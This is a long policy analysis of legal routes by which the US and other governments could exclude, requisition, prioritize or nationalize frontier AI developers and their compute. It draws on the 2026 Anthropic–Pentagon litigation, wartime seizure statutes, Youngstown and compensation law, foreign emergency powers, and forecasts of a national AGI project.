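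On the First Amendment, the two judges drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. In Katsas's opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had publicly argued for limits on AI for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that the limits had been in force for two years without trouble, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing cannot show which judge is right, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the Pentagon in the same statement. Michael's memo supports both readings, because it says that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

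The third judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The majority's reading could extend to other developers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every frontier model. If unpredictability and a refused contract term together make a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon can exclude any developer that turns down its terms. Anthropic warns of this in its petition for a rehearing, according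 to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers it likely that the full court will take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts and its contractors' work for it. The September ruling does not save Trump's ban for civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

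Neither court had to decide whether the DPA could force Anthropic to serve the Pentagon. Katsas's view that the dispute was essentially contractual would probably weaken a First Amendment defense against an order to drop the usage policy. It would do less to weaken that defense against an order to retrain the model.

### Replacing Claude instead of compelling Anthropic

During the litigation, the Pentagon moved its work to other models. On March 5 its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Vincent reports that, according to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok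 faster than both. Michael was not a neutral judge, since he had run the failed negotiations and written the memo against Anthropic, but nothing suggests that the replacements left a serious gap.

With substitutes available, excluding Anthropic had clear advantages over a DPA order. The Pentagon did not need a reluctant company's cooperation, and it could threaten a far larger financial loss than the DPA's $10,000 fine. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Anthropic still refused, which suggests that a determined developer can withstand even severe commercial pressure. Other developers had less reason to resist, since they had mostly accepted the Pentagon's terms already and could now see what refusing might cost.

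The move also took more than six months, even with several willing suppliers and strong political backing. Switching that slowly would be of little use in a crisis that lasts a few weeks, so the government might then find compulsion more attractive than it did in 2026, even if rival models were just as good.

The dispute is weaker evidence of how the government would treat a developer that has no rival. Hegseth could do without Claude, and he was arguing about how he was permitted to use a model that his staff already had, so he never had to decide how far he would go to get scarce capacity. Mythos was a closer test because in the spring it seemed to be ahead of other models at finding flaws in software. Officials sought access to it by negotiation, even though the government was still defending its ban on Anthropic in court. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for talks that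 Anthropic described as productive, and the company committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

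## Taking property: requisition powers in the United States and elsewhere

If the Pentagon had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, it would still have needed Anthropic's engineers to do what the order required. A requisition removes that dependence because the state takes property, or the temporary use of it, and runs it with its own people or a manager it chooses. The owner normally has a claim to compensation and may get the property back.

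The export directive of June 2026 stopped Anthropic from offering two models, but it was not a requisition because the government did not acquire any chips, copies of the weights or computing time. American requisition law mostly dates from the world wars and the Korean War, when the government needed factories, ships and steel. Its use for AI therefore depends largely on whether its wording covers a data center, a file of weights or a service running on rented machines.

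### The requisition power that expired in 1953

The DPA originally included a general power of requisition. Title II of the 1950 Act let the president take equipment, supplies and component parts, along with the materials or facilities needed to make, service or operate them. He first had to determine that the property was needed for national defense, that the need could not wait or be met from another source, and that he had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms.

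Servers full of AI chips are clearly equipment, and a data center is a facility needed to operate them. Officials could also have taken the disks that hold a model's weights, but a judge might have doubted that the file itself counts as equipment or supplies. Title II covered property and not services, so officials who wanted a running model would have had to take the parts and assemble them. They would also have struggled to show that there was no other source when several developers sell models of similar ability.

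That power ended on June 30, 1953, four weeks before the Korean armistice, according to the Congressional Research Service's testimony to Congress (2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, notes that Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven titles that year. An older law, from 1940, let the president requisition military materials whose export the government had banned or restricted. It would have fit the situation in June 2026, when the government had just restricted the export of two models, but the US Code's *Requisition of Military Equipment, Materials and Supplies* (2014) lists it as terminated too. The bill to modernize the DPA would renumber the present Title III as Title II, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a future use of "Title II" could be a loan rather than a requisition.

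### Seizing a plant after a refused order

The closest surviving power is 50 U.S.C. 3816, the US Code's *Utilization of industry* (2019), which comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948. The president can order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission, and the company must give the order whatever priority he sets. If the company refuses, falls behind or delivers goods of the wrong quality, he may take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency operate it. The government pays rent. An executive who willfully refuses the order faces up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

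The section requires neither a war nor a declared emergency, and it was still in the US Code in 2026. The section's term "other facility" is broad enough to cover a data center, but the president can seize one only after the company fails to fill an order for an article or material, and a model's answer is hard to describe as either. The government would have a stronger case if it ordered a copy of the weights on a disk, which is an object the company can hand over. The copy would have to be for the armed forces alone, so a civilian agency could not use the section to get one.

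Large orders also face a delay. Before placing an order worth more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous congressional session, during which either house may block it. The one-house veto is probably invalid, because the Supreme Court rejected such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the waiting period may survive. Anthropic spent $25 million on computing about every five and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would therefore have no duty to fill any large order for inference for at least two months, whereas a DX order under the DPA involves no such wait. Officials could split the purchase into smaller orders, though a court might treat them as one.

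The section fits hardware makers much better, because servers are articles and a company that assembles them operates a plant. The president could in principle order servers for the army and seize the assembly plant if the company refused.

War gives the president further powers. Under 10 U.S.C. 4882, *Industrial mobilization*, the president may seize a plant in war, or when war is imminent, if its owner refuses to make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". "Supplies" is a broader term than "articles", but the plant must be able to manufacture them, and running a model is not ordinarily considered manufacturing. A third law, 50 U.S.C. 82, covers wartime procurement. Its definition of "factory", given in PocketLaw's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, includes a building used for "any process", which fairly describes a data center. Its definition of war material includes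 equipment for airplanes and whatever is required to produce that equipment. A lawyer could make an aggressive argument that this covers a coding model that writes a drone maker's flight software, but the argument would not work for a model that summarizes intelligence reports.

### Wartime control of communications and power

Most users reach a frontier model over a network, and the president has strong wartime powers over networks under 47 U.S.C. 606. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on a legal news site, warns that these powers are sweeping and available in wartime or a national emergency. The statute is narrower than that, because each power has its own conditions. The president can make carriers prioritize essential communications only while the United States is at war. He can take over radio stations in any national emergency he proclaims, but he can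 take over wire communication facilities only during a state or threat of war and for up to six months afterward.

The radio power also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, provided they are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computer chips emit radiation in that range, but no server rack is suitable as such an aid, so this provision does not cover a data center's servers.

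The reach of the wire power depends on how the law defines wire communication. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934), an early text of the law from the federal communications regulator, defines it as sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by cable, including the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A government lawyer could argue that a chatbot's answer is writing sent by cable and that it originates in the data center. The developer would reply that its main business is producing the answer and that sending it is incidental. The developer seems to have the better argument, since otherwise almost any office with a computer would be a communications facility.

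Even with control of only the cables, the government could block commercial requests before they reached the data center, leaving its machines free for military work. This would be a crude form of priority access, and the developer would still have to keep the model running. A past president delegated these powers to the director of the White House science policy office, one of the offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The director can use them only after the president makes the required proclamation.

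A separate statute, 16 U.S.C. 809 (US Code, 2015), allows the government to take over a federally licensed hydropower project for any purpose "involving the safety of the United States" and requires it to pay for the use. Controlling a dam might let officials keep a data center supplied with power during a shortage, or cut it off, but would not give them the right to use its chips.

### Why the president cannot rely on inherent power

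In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without relying on any statute. After a wage dispute that began in late 1951, the steelworkers' union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills. The order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, left the existing managers in place. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the United States, and the companies could keep paying dividends.

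The government argued that the president had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. On June 2, the Supreme Court rejected this six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes then allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called one of them, part of the DPA's Title II, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize businesses to settle labor disputes. Truman's role as commander in chief did not give him the power either, because taking property to keep factories running was a job for lawmakers.

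A president who seized a data center on his own authority today would have less legal support than Truman, who could have used Title II. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which lawyers now cite more often than Black's, might help him. Jackson thought presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress and uncertain when Congress has been silent. The government could argue that Congress let Title II lapse because a war was ending, without meaning to forbid later seizures. The developer would point out that Congress has left requisition out of every renewal of the DPA since 1953.

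The case also shows how much a government can gain from a seizure that turns out to be illegal. The courts took nearly eight weeks to reach a final decision, and the government could hold the mills for almost all of that time. The steel companies got their mills back in much the same condition, but a developer might get its servers back after officials had copied the weights, and no court order could undo what the government had learned. A developer would therefore need a restraining order within hours.

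### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure it by the owner's loss at market prices, not by the taker's gain. If the government took over all of Anthropic's computing for a month, the starting point might be the rent on those machines, which would be a little over $3 billion at the company's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. The company could not claim more merely because its model had become vital to a war.

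Rent alone would not compensate a developer for customers who left during a seizure. The US Supreme Court's official summary of *Youngstown* describes the damage from seizing going businesses as difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure. That was one reason the justices did not make the steel companies wait and sue for money afterward. The closest precedent on lost customers is probably *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949). The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the company could no longer serve its regular customers. The Court held that the company was entitled to compensation for the temporary loss of its trade routes as well as for the building and machines. A developer whose service the government took over could make a similar claim, but it would have to prove how many customers left because of the seizure rather than for a better model.

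Customers have a weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a contract to purchase steel cheaply because the government had requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), a paper mill won compensation after the government requisitioned the output of a power company at Niagara Falls, because the mill held a property right in the water that the government diverted. A business that buys tokens as it needs them looks like the steel buyer. A developer that leases particular machines from a cloud company might resemble the paper mill, depending largely on how its lease describes those machines.

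Model weights are a stranger case because the government can take a copy and leave the original with the developer. The Supreme Court recognized in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. If officials keep their copy secret and use it only for defense, the developer may have lost little more than a license fee. If the copy leaks, the developer could lose most of the value of a model that cost billions. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, patent and copyright owners can sue the government for money when it uses their property without permission, but they normally can't get an order to stop the use. The statute would make it easier for officials to keep using a copy they already had, but it would not force the developer to hand one over.

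Payment may also come slowly. Under the communications statute, an owner who disputes the president's figure gets only 75% of it and must sue for the rest. If the president certified $1 billion for a month's use and the developer disputed it, the developer would receive $750 million while a court decided what the use was worth.

### What officials would have to take

A working AI service has several parts, often with different owners.

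| Part | Who may hold it | What officials lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and cooling | A data center landlord or a cloud company | A place to run the machines |
| Chips and network links | A cloud company, a leasing company or the developer | Any computing capacity |
| Electricity | A utility, or the owner of turbines on the site | The ability to turn the chips on |
| Weights | The developer, with copies on its cloud companies' machines | The frontier model itself |
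| Serving software | The developer, the cloud company or both | Much of the possible speed |
| Skilled staff | Nobody, since they can resign | Repairs, updates and advice |
| Cloud contracts | The developer as customer, the cloud company as supplier | A claim on machines at other sites |

Suppose that officials seize a hypothetical site with 100 racks of 72 GB300 chips each. If they take only the building, the machines inside still belong to others. If they also take the chips and the power, they have computing capacity but may not have a frontier model to run on it. The developer probably encrypts its weights in storage and keeps the keys elsewhere, and the copy in the chips' working memory is lost when the power goes off. An order against the landlord would not oblige the developer to supply a key.

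Officials could load an open model instead. At Nvidia's rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the site's 7,200 chips could run about 414,000 agents. Open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber operations, so for many government tasks the seizure would have given officials most of what they needed without a closed model's weights. They would need those weights only for work in which that lag matters. The same chips would then run between 7,000 and 41,000 agents, by the earlier rough figures for the best models.

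If the government took only the weights, it could run its copy on its own machines without the developer's usage policy, and the developer could go on serving its customers. Nobody would lose capacity, but the government would gain none beyond the chips it already had. A state must therefore take chips to get more computing capacity and weights to escape the developer's terms, though the model may still follow some of those terms because of its training.

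Without good serving software, an emergency team could easily get a model to answer questions while wasting most of the machines' capacity. The software must sort requests, manage the chips' memory and move work around failed parts to keep large batches full. Good open software exists for open models, but a closed model may need the developer's own code. Officials who copied the weights without that code might spend weeks making the model run well.

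Staff are the hardest part to take, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. Truman could leave the steel managers in place because they obeyed under protest. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that a determined government could take data centers and even weights, but that much of the most valuable knowledge exists only in the heads of researchers who can leave.

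This argument is stronger for the next model than for the present one. Running a finished model takes far fewer people than developing the next one, and a cloud company's engineers may already know how to do most of the work. jhallard accepts that existing machines could change hands within weeks if the new operator knows how to use them, but also calls a seized model a depreciating asset that would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter and might trail what capable hobbyists can run within a year. Those timelines come from an invented scenario and could be wrong by months. Even so, a government that expects a long conflict would need a steady supply of new models, which a single seizure cannot provide.

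As the last row of the table shows, a government might seize a developer's property and still miss most of its inference capacity, because developers rent many of their machines. An order against the developer might let officials take over its leases, but the cloud companies own the chips and may have promised some of them to other customers. Officials would need further orders for each owner and for every power supplier that objected. A DX order reaches much of this supply chain by passing from supplier to supplier, so requisition is attractive mainly when someone in the chain refuses to perform.

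### EU priority powers and French requisition

The European Union has two emergency laws that deal with priority, though people sometimes describe them as requisition powers. Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, the Council, where the member governments meet, can declare a semiconductor crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission may then require chip factories with a special status under the Act to accept and prioritize orders for critical sectors such as health, energy and defense. It may require the same of other chip companies that accepted this possibility in return for public money. A priority-rated order overrides the supplier's other contracts, and the buyer pays a fair price.

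This power does not cover data centers or models. The Commission could use it to get chips for a hospital's computers, but the leading AI chips are made outside the EU, so a priority order in Europe would do little to expand capacity for frontier models.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which applies from May 2026, looks more promising because it covers crises in general. Once the Council has activated the act's emergency mode, the Commission can send companies priority-rated requests for crisis-relevant goods. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other obligations. However, the act leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act, and the requests concern goods, so they don't cover inference unless lawyers treat a running model as a good. A European developer could still volunteer, and the request might protect it from customers who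 sued over the delay.

Member states keep their own powers over national security, and France's are much stronger. A military planning law of August 2023 rewrote the requisition rules in the French Defense Code. In response to a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities, the protection of its population or its territory, the cabinet can issue a decree requisitioning any person, company, property or service needed to meet the threat. The prime minister can also act by decree in urgent cases to protect national defense. The measures must be proportionate, and the government may use them only when it has no other adequate means available in time. Refusing to comply is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000.

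French requisition law fits inference best of the laws compared here. It covers services by name, so officials would not have to classify a model's answers as articles or a data center as a factory. They could order Mistral AI, a developer in Paris, to serve the army, order a cloud company to provide the capacity, and require engineers to stay at their posts. French requisition is therefore broader than taking possession, because it can also compel people and companies to perform services. The government would still depend on their effort, though they could face prison for refusing. It could also take an American cloud company's servers in France, but it could not make a developer in San Francisco send the keys to its weights.

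### Britain and China

British ministers can make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These may do anything an act of Parliament could do, and the Act expressly allows the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". Human rights law would usually still require some payment. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

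The power could cover a data center, its chips and probably a copy of a model's weights. Ministers could also require the operator to keep the service running. But they would need an emergency, such as a war that threatens serious damage to British security, or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting energy supplies or communications. They would also have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law was not enough. A shortage of AI agents in a ministry would hardly qualify, but it might if hospitals or the power grid had come to depend on those agents. The government did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how courts would apply it to computing.

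China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows requisition on a larger scale. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can order general or partial mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. If official reserves then fall short, authorities may requisition civilian resources, which the law defines as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials used for production, services or daily life. Every organization must accept requisition, with narrow exceptions for household necessities and for places such as nursing homes. The authorities must return what they used and pay compensation for damage and direct economic losses.

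Data centers and chips clearly fall within that definition, and weights could count as "other materials". The law also allows special control measures over telecommunications and information networks, which come much closer to covering a running AI service than anything in the American communications statute. The authorities can require most adults of working age to perform defense service, including support for military operations, and this could include engineers. China could therefore take nearly every component in the table under one law, provided that the components were inside the country and the Standing Committee had ordered mobilization. There is no known case of China using this power on a developer, perhaps because officials have other ways of influencing developers in peacetime.

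### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no developer like Anthropic or OpenAI to requisition, but they may have chips. If their law covers data centers, they can take domestic machines and run an open model on them. With 10,000 requisitioned GB300 chips, a country could run about 575,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro at Nvidia's rate, which would be a large addition to most civil services. A shortage of electricity or skilled operators might limit them sooner than a lack of models.

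A data center abroad may also belong to an American cloud company that runs an American developer's closed model. The local government could seize the machines, but the developer could withhold the keys, updates and later versions. The cloud company could also face conflicting demands if the local government claimed its machines while the US government required it to serve American orders first. Both governments would have legal authority for their demands, but the one in physical control of the site would control the chips.

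The Dutch government ran into a related problem in the autumn of 2025, when it used its Goods Availability Act of 1952 to gain a say in the decisions of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from the Dongguan plant that finishes most of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had legal control over the company but not over an essential stage of production. A government that seized a local data center would similarly lack control over the American weights it needed.

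Foreign users have little protection if the United States claims capacity first. To fill a rated order from the Pentagon, a developer may cut off a bank in Milan as readily as one in Ohio. American law would shield the developer from damages for complying, though a foreign court might not apply that rule. Foreign users could lose capacity even if the order did not mention data centers abroad, because a developer that gives its American machines to the Pentagon can move its best American customers onto foreign servers.

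The US government can also cut off foreigners' access when it doesn't want the capacity for itself, as it did in June 2026. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the first to regain access to Mythos 5 were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The government put Americans first when it decided who could return, but this is only indirect evidence of what it would do in a shortage, because it had acted over security and was not short of computing.

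The legal basis for cutting off remote users is less clear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes control over a model's weights from control over its outputs and over remote use of the service. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they never leave the developer's servers when a customer in Milan asks a question. Some outputs, such as working attack code, might also count as controlled technology. Export rules have traditionally not covered foreigners who merely use American software over a network. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein still finds the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face. A developer that receives such a letter also has strong reasons to obey first and argue later,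 as Anthropic did.

Allies have one formal way to improve their position. Under security-of-supply arrangements with the Pentagon, countries such as Britain and Japan can request a priority rating for defense orders they place with American companies. An allied defense ministry that needed a frontier model could in principle get a DO rating for its order and be served before every unrated American customer. But the Pentagon decides whether to grant the rating, and an ally would be asking for scarce capacity when the Pentagon was most likely to want it too.

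## Nationalizing a developer or creating a single state project

Nationalization gives a government ownership or lasting control of a whole company, including its leases, staff contracts and future models, whereas a requisition covers particular property and is usually temporary. A government that nationalized a developer would not have to rely on a seized model that goes out of date, and it could decide whom to serve first without issuing an order each time.

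People also use "nationalization" for much weaker measures. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. Discussions of nationalizing AI have included a gift of 5% of a company's shares, a 50% tax on stock, a joint venture with the Pentagon and a guarded site for a few hundred researchers. The guarded site might leave a hospital that needs the same chips with no service at all, while the gift of shares would hardly affect it.

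### What other customers would lose

President Wilson put the overloaded US railroads under federal control in December 1917. By then, officials had marked so many shipments as urgent that the priority tags had become useless, and freight cars were piling up near the eastern ports. The government ran the railroads as one system until March 1920, favoring war traffic but still carrying other traffic. The railroads' owners kept their shares and received guaranteed payments, but a state that owned an AI developer would face the same operating choices.

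A state owner would probably ration inference too. It could stop commercial service, but it would then have to replthe revenue from customers, and Anthropic's computing alone costs about $40 billion a year at its latest rate. Full ownership would also add less capacity than officials might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and they rent many of their machines. Their share may rise a good deal within a few years.

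An ordinary minority stake would not affect commercial inference. A 5% shareholder gets dividends and votes, but no right to inference capacity. The stake might even make officials slightly more reluctant to take capacity from paying customers, since each dollar of profit the company lost would cost the Treasury five cents.

However, a small stake can come with special rights. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in a developer could in principle carry a veto over large sales of capacity, which would give the government a say in who gets capacity first while owning very little of the company.

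A government can also gain lasting control of a developer without owning shares, through contracts and security rules. It could require security clearances for the developer's staff, approve releases, and decide where the best model may run. That last rule would indirectly ration inference in the government's favor. If a model could run only in guarded data centers, as models used for the Pentagon's classified work already do, commercial customers would get whatever capacity those sites had left over, or an older model elsewhere.

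The most drastic version is a new state-led project that pools the computing power of several private companies. Its usual purpose is to train a much stronger model. Chips used for training cannot serve customers at the same time, so commercial inference would stop on every machine the project took. The effect on the rest of the market would depend on the project's size.

### Forecasts of a government project

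The best-known forecast is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to have some kind of project under way by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly what this report calls human-level AI. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to follow. His claim is mainly a prediction that officials will not leave superintelligence to a startup once they believe it is close and will decide wars.

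He imagined a joint venture of developers, cloud companies and the government rather than a seizure by soldiers. The developers would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and the venture's relationship with the Pentagon would resemble Boeing's. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the core researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner says little about what would happen to existing customers during the project. He wants it to "use every GPU we can find", which would leave few chips to serve them, and he expects civilian uses to follow once the initial danger has passed. His analogy is Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. But airlines in the 1940s did not already depend on the 707, whereas a company that has rebuilt its customer service around Claude or ChatGPT could not easily wait for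 the danger to pass.

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Despite the name, the commission proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies rather than a state laboratory. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the AI industry's inputs a DX rating, the higher priority level under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Under this plan, developers would stay private, but the project's orders would take priority over everyone else's, and commercial users would get what remained.

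*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more specific about whose computers a project would use. In one of its two endings, the president invokes the DPA to shut down the AGI work of five trailing American developers and has most of their computing power sold to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. For comparison, the real OpenAI had roughly 11% at the end of 2025. Earlier in the scenario, the Chinese state gathers about half of China's AI computing power under one developer.

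*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) similarly suggests that the government could use the DPA to tie up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, without changing the ownership of any company. This is legally plausible but untested. Commerce can already order a company to cap a given use of its facilities. Forcing one private company to sell its servers to another would stretch the Act much further, because the text mentions allocating facilities but not transferring them.

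In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis made a different prediction. It expects "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually adds controls as its security worries grow and takes full ownership only as a last resort. The measures it lists range from monitoring and security clearances to board seats, use permits for chips and a complete buyout. The group expects this gradual approach because the companies are enormous and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, officials believe that competition keeps America ahead, and officials can usually get what they want with less trouble than a takeover.

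Both forecasts allow for private companies, but they differ on consolidation. Aschenbrenner expects the government to end up with a single project, while Convergence Analysis expects several tightly controlled developers. The difference matters a lot to other users of AI, because controlled developers would still have customers.

### How large a project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025, Epoch AI) estimates how much computing power the United States could put behind one training run by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government starts the project and pools private computing power, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo program (0.8%) did at its peak. Today those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

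Their first method starts from the Apollo figure. Suppose the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. The hardware is then worth

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $780 billion

at the first year's prices. In 2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips bought about 22 billion operations a second. Berg and Ho double that for training at lower numerical precision, assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, and run them for 100 days. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Their second method projects Nvidia's sales in the United States and assumes that the project gets most of the chips. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

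Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two. A training run of that size would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and about 500 times as large as the largest known when they wrote. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average use, and thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government used the DPA to prioritize the project's orders. They also assumed that the government could use the DPA to requisition nearby power plants. That requisition authority lapsed in 1953, though an allocation order might have a similar effect.

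Berg and Ho list other reasons for caution. A project on this scale might start only in a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Developers also normally run many smaller experiments before a very large one, and more funding cannot replace the time those experiments take.

The estimate is also out of date. Private spending on AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so an Apollo-sized budget would be about a quarter of what companies already spend. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will pass the equivalent of 160 million H100s by the end of 2027, and a project with 27 million would take about a sixth of it. That would hurt commercial users and prices would jump, but most commercial inference could continue.

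The government could still pool the country's computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that putting it under one organization would give that organization four or five times as much as the largest project has, even if power plants were built no faster. The additional computing power would come from other developers, leaving them less for research and for serving customers.

### What has happened since

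The closest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. Officials compared its scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to McKenzie (2025), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. But the Energy Department describes the goal as doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which is different from building AGI first.

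The order directs the energy secretary to build a platform around the national laboratories' supercomputers. Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The order does not merge any developers or take their chips, so commercial inference continues as before.

Companies have contributed computing power to the Genesis Mission voluntarily. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. The pledge is generous to scientists, but Anthropic alone spends as much on computing in about three weeks. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the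 first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects.

In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the mission's leader, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it. The dispute is over existing grants, a scale of funding far below 0.8% of GDP.

Discussion of public ownership has focused more on money than on capacity. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, adding, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By then, OpenAI and the administration had been talking for more than a year without agreeing on terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

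News emerged in early July that OpenAI was considering giving the US government a 5% stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

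A government stake in an AI developer would have precedents. The government has announced about 30 such deals and owns roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, according to a guest in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It paid for the Intel shares with leftover grant money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking. There is no similar fund for AI developers, so Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Axios also points to a conflict of interest, because a government that owned shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether it held back the company's next model. Some investors thought OpenAI was just trying to win favor.

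A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18 would take ten times as much, through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) describes the bill as applying to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. The president would choose seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the shares.

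With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. It would have no direct say over who has to wait to use a model, since managers decide that and shareholders only elect the board above them. The bill might affect capacity more immediately through another clause, which makes large companies split their AI business from the rest. Google, for example, would have to decide which company got the data centers that serve both Gemini and its search engine.

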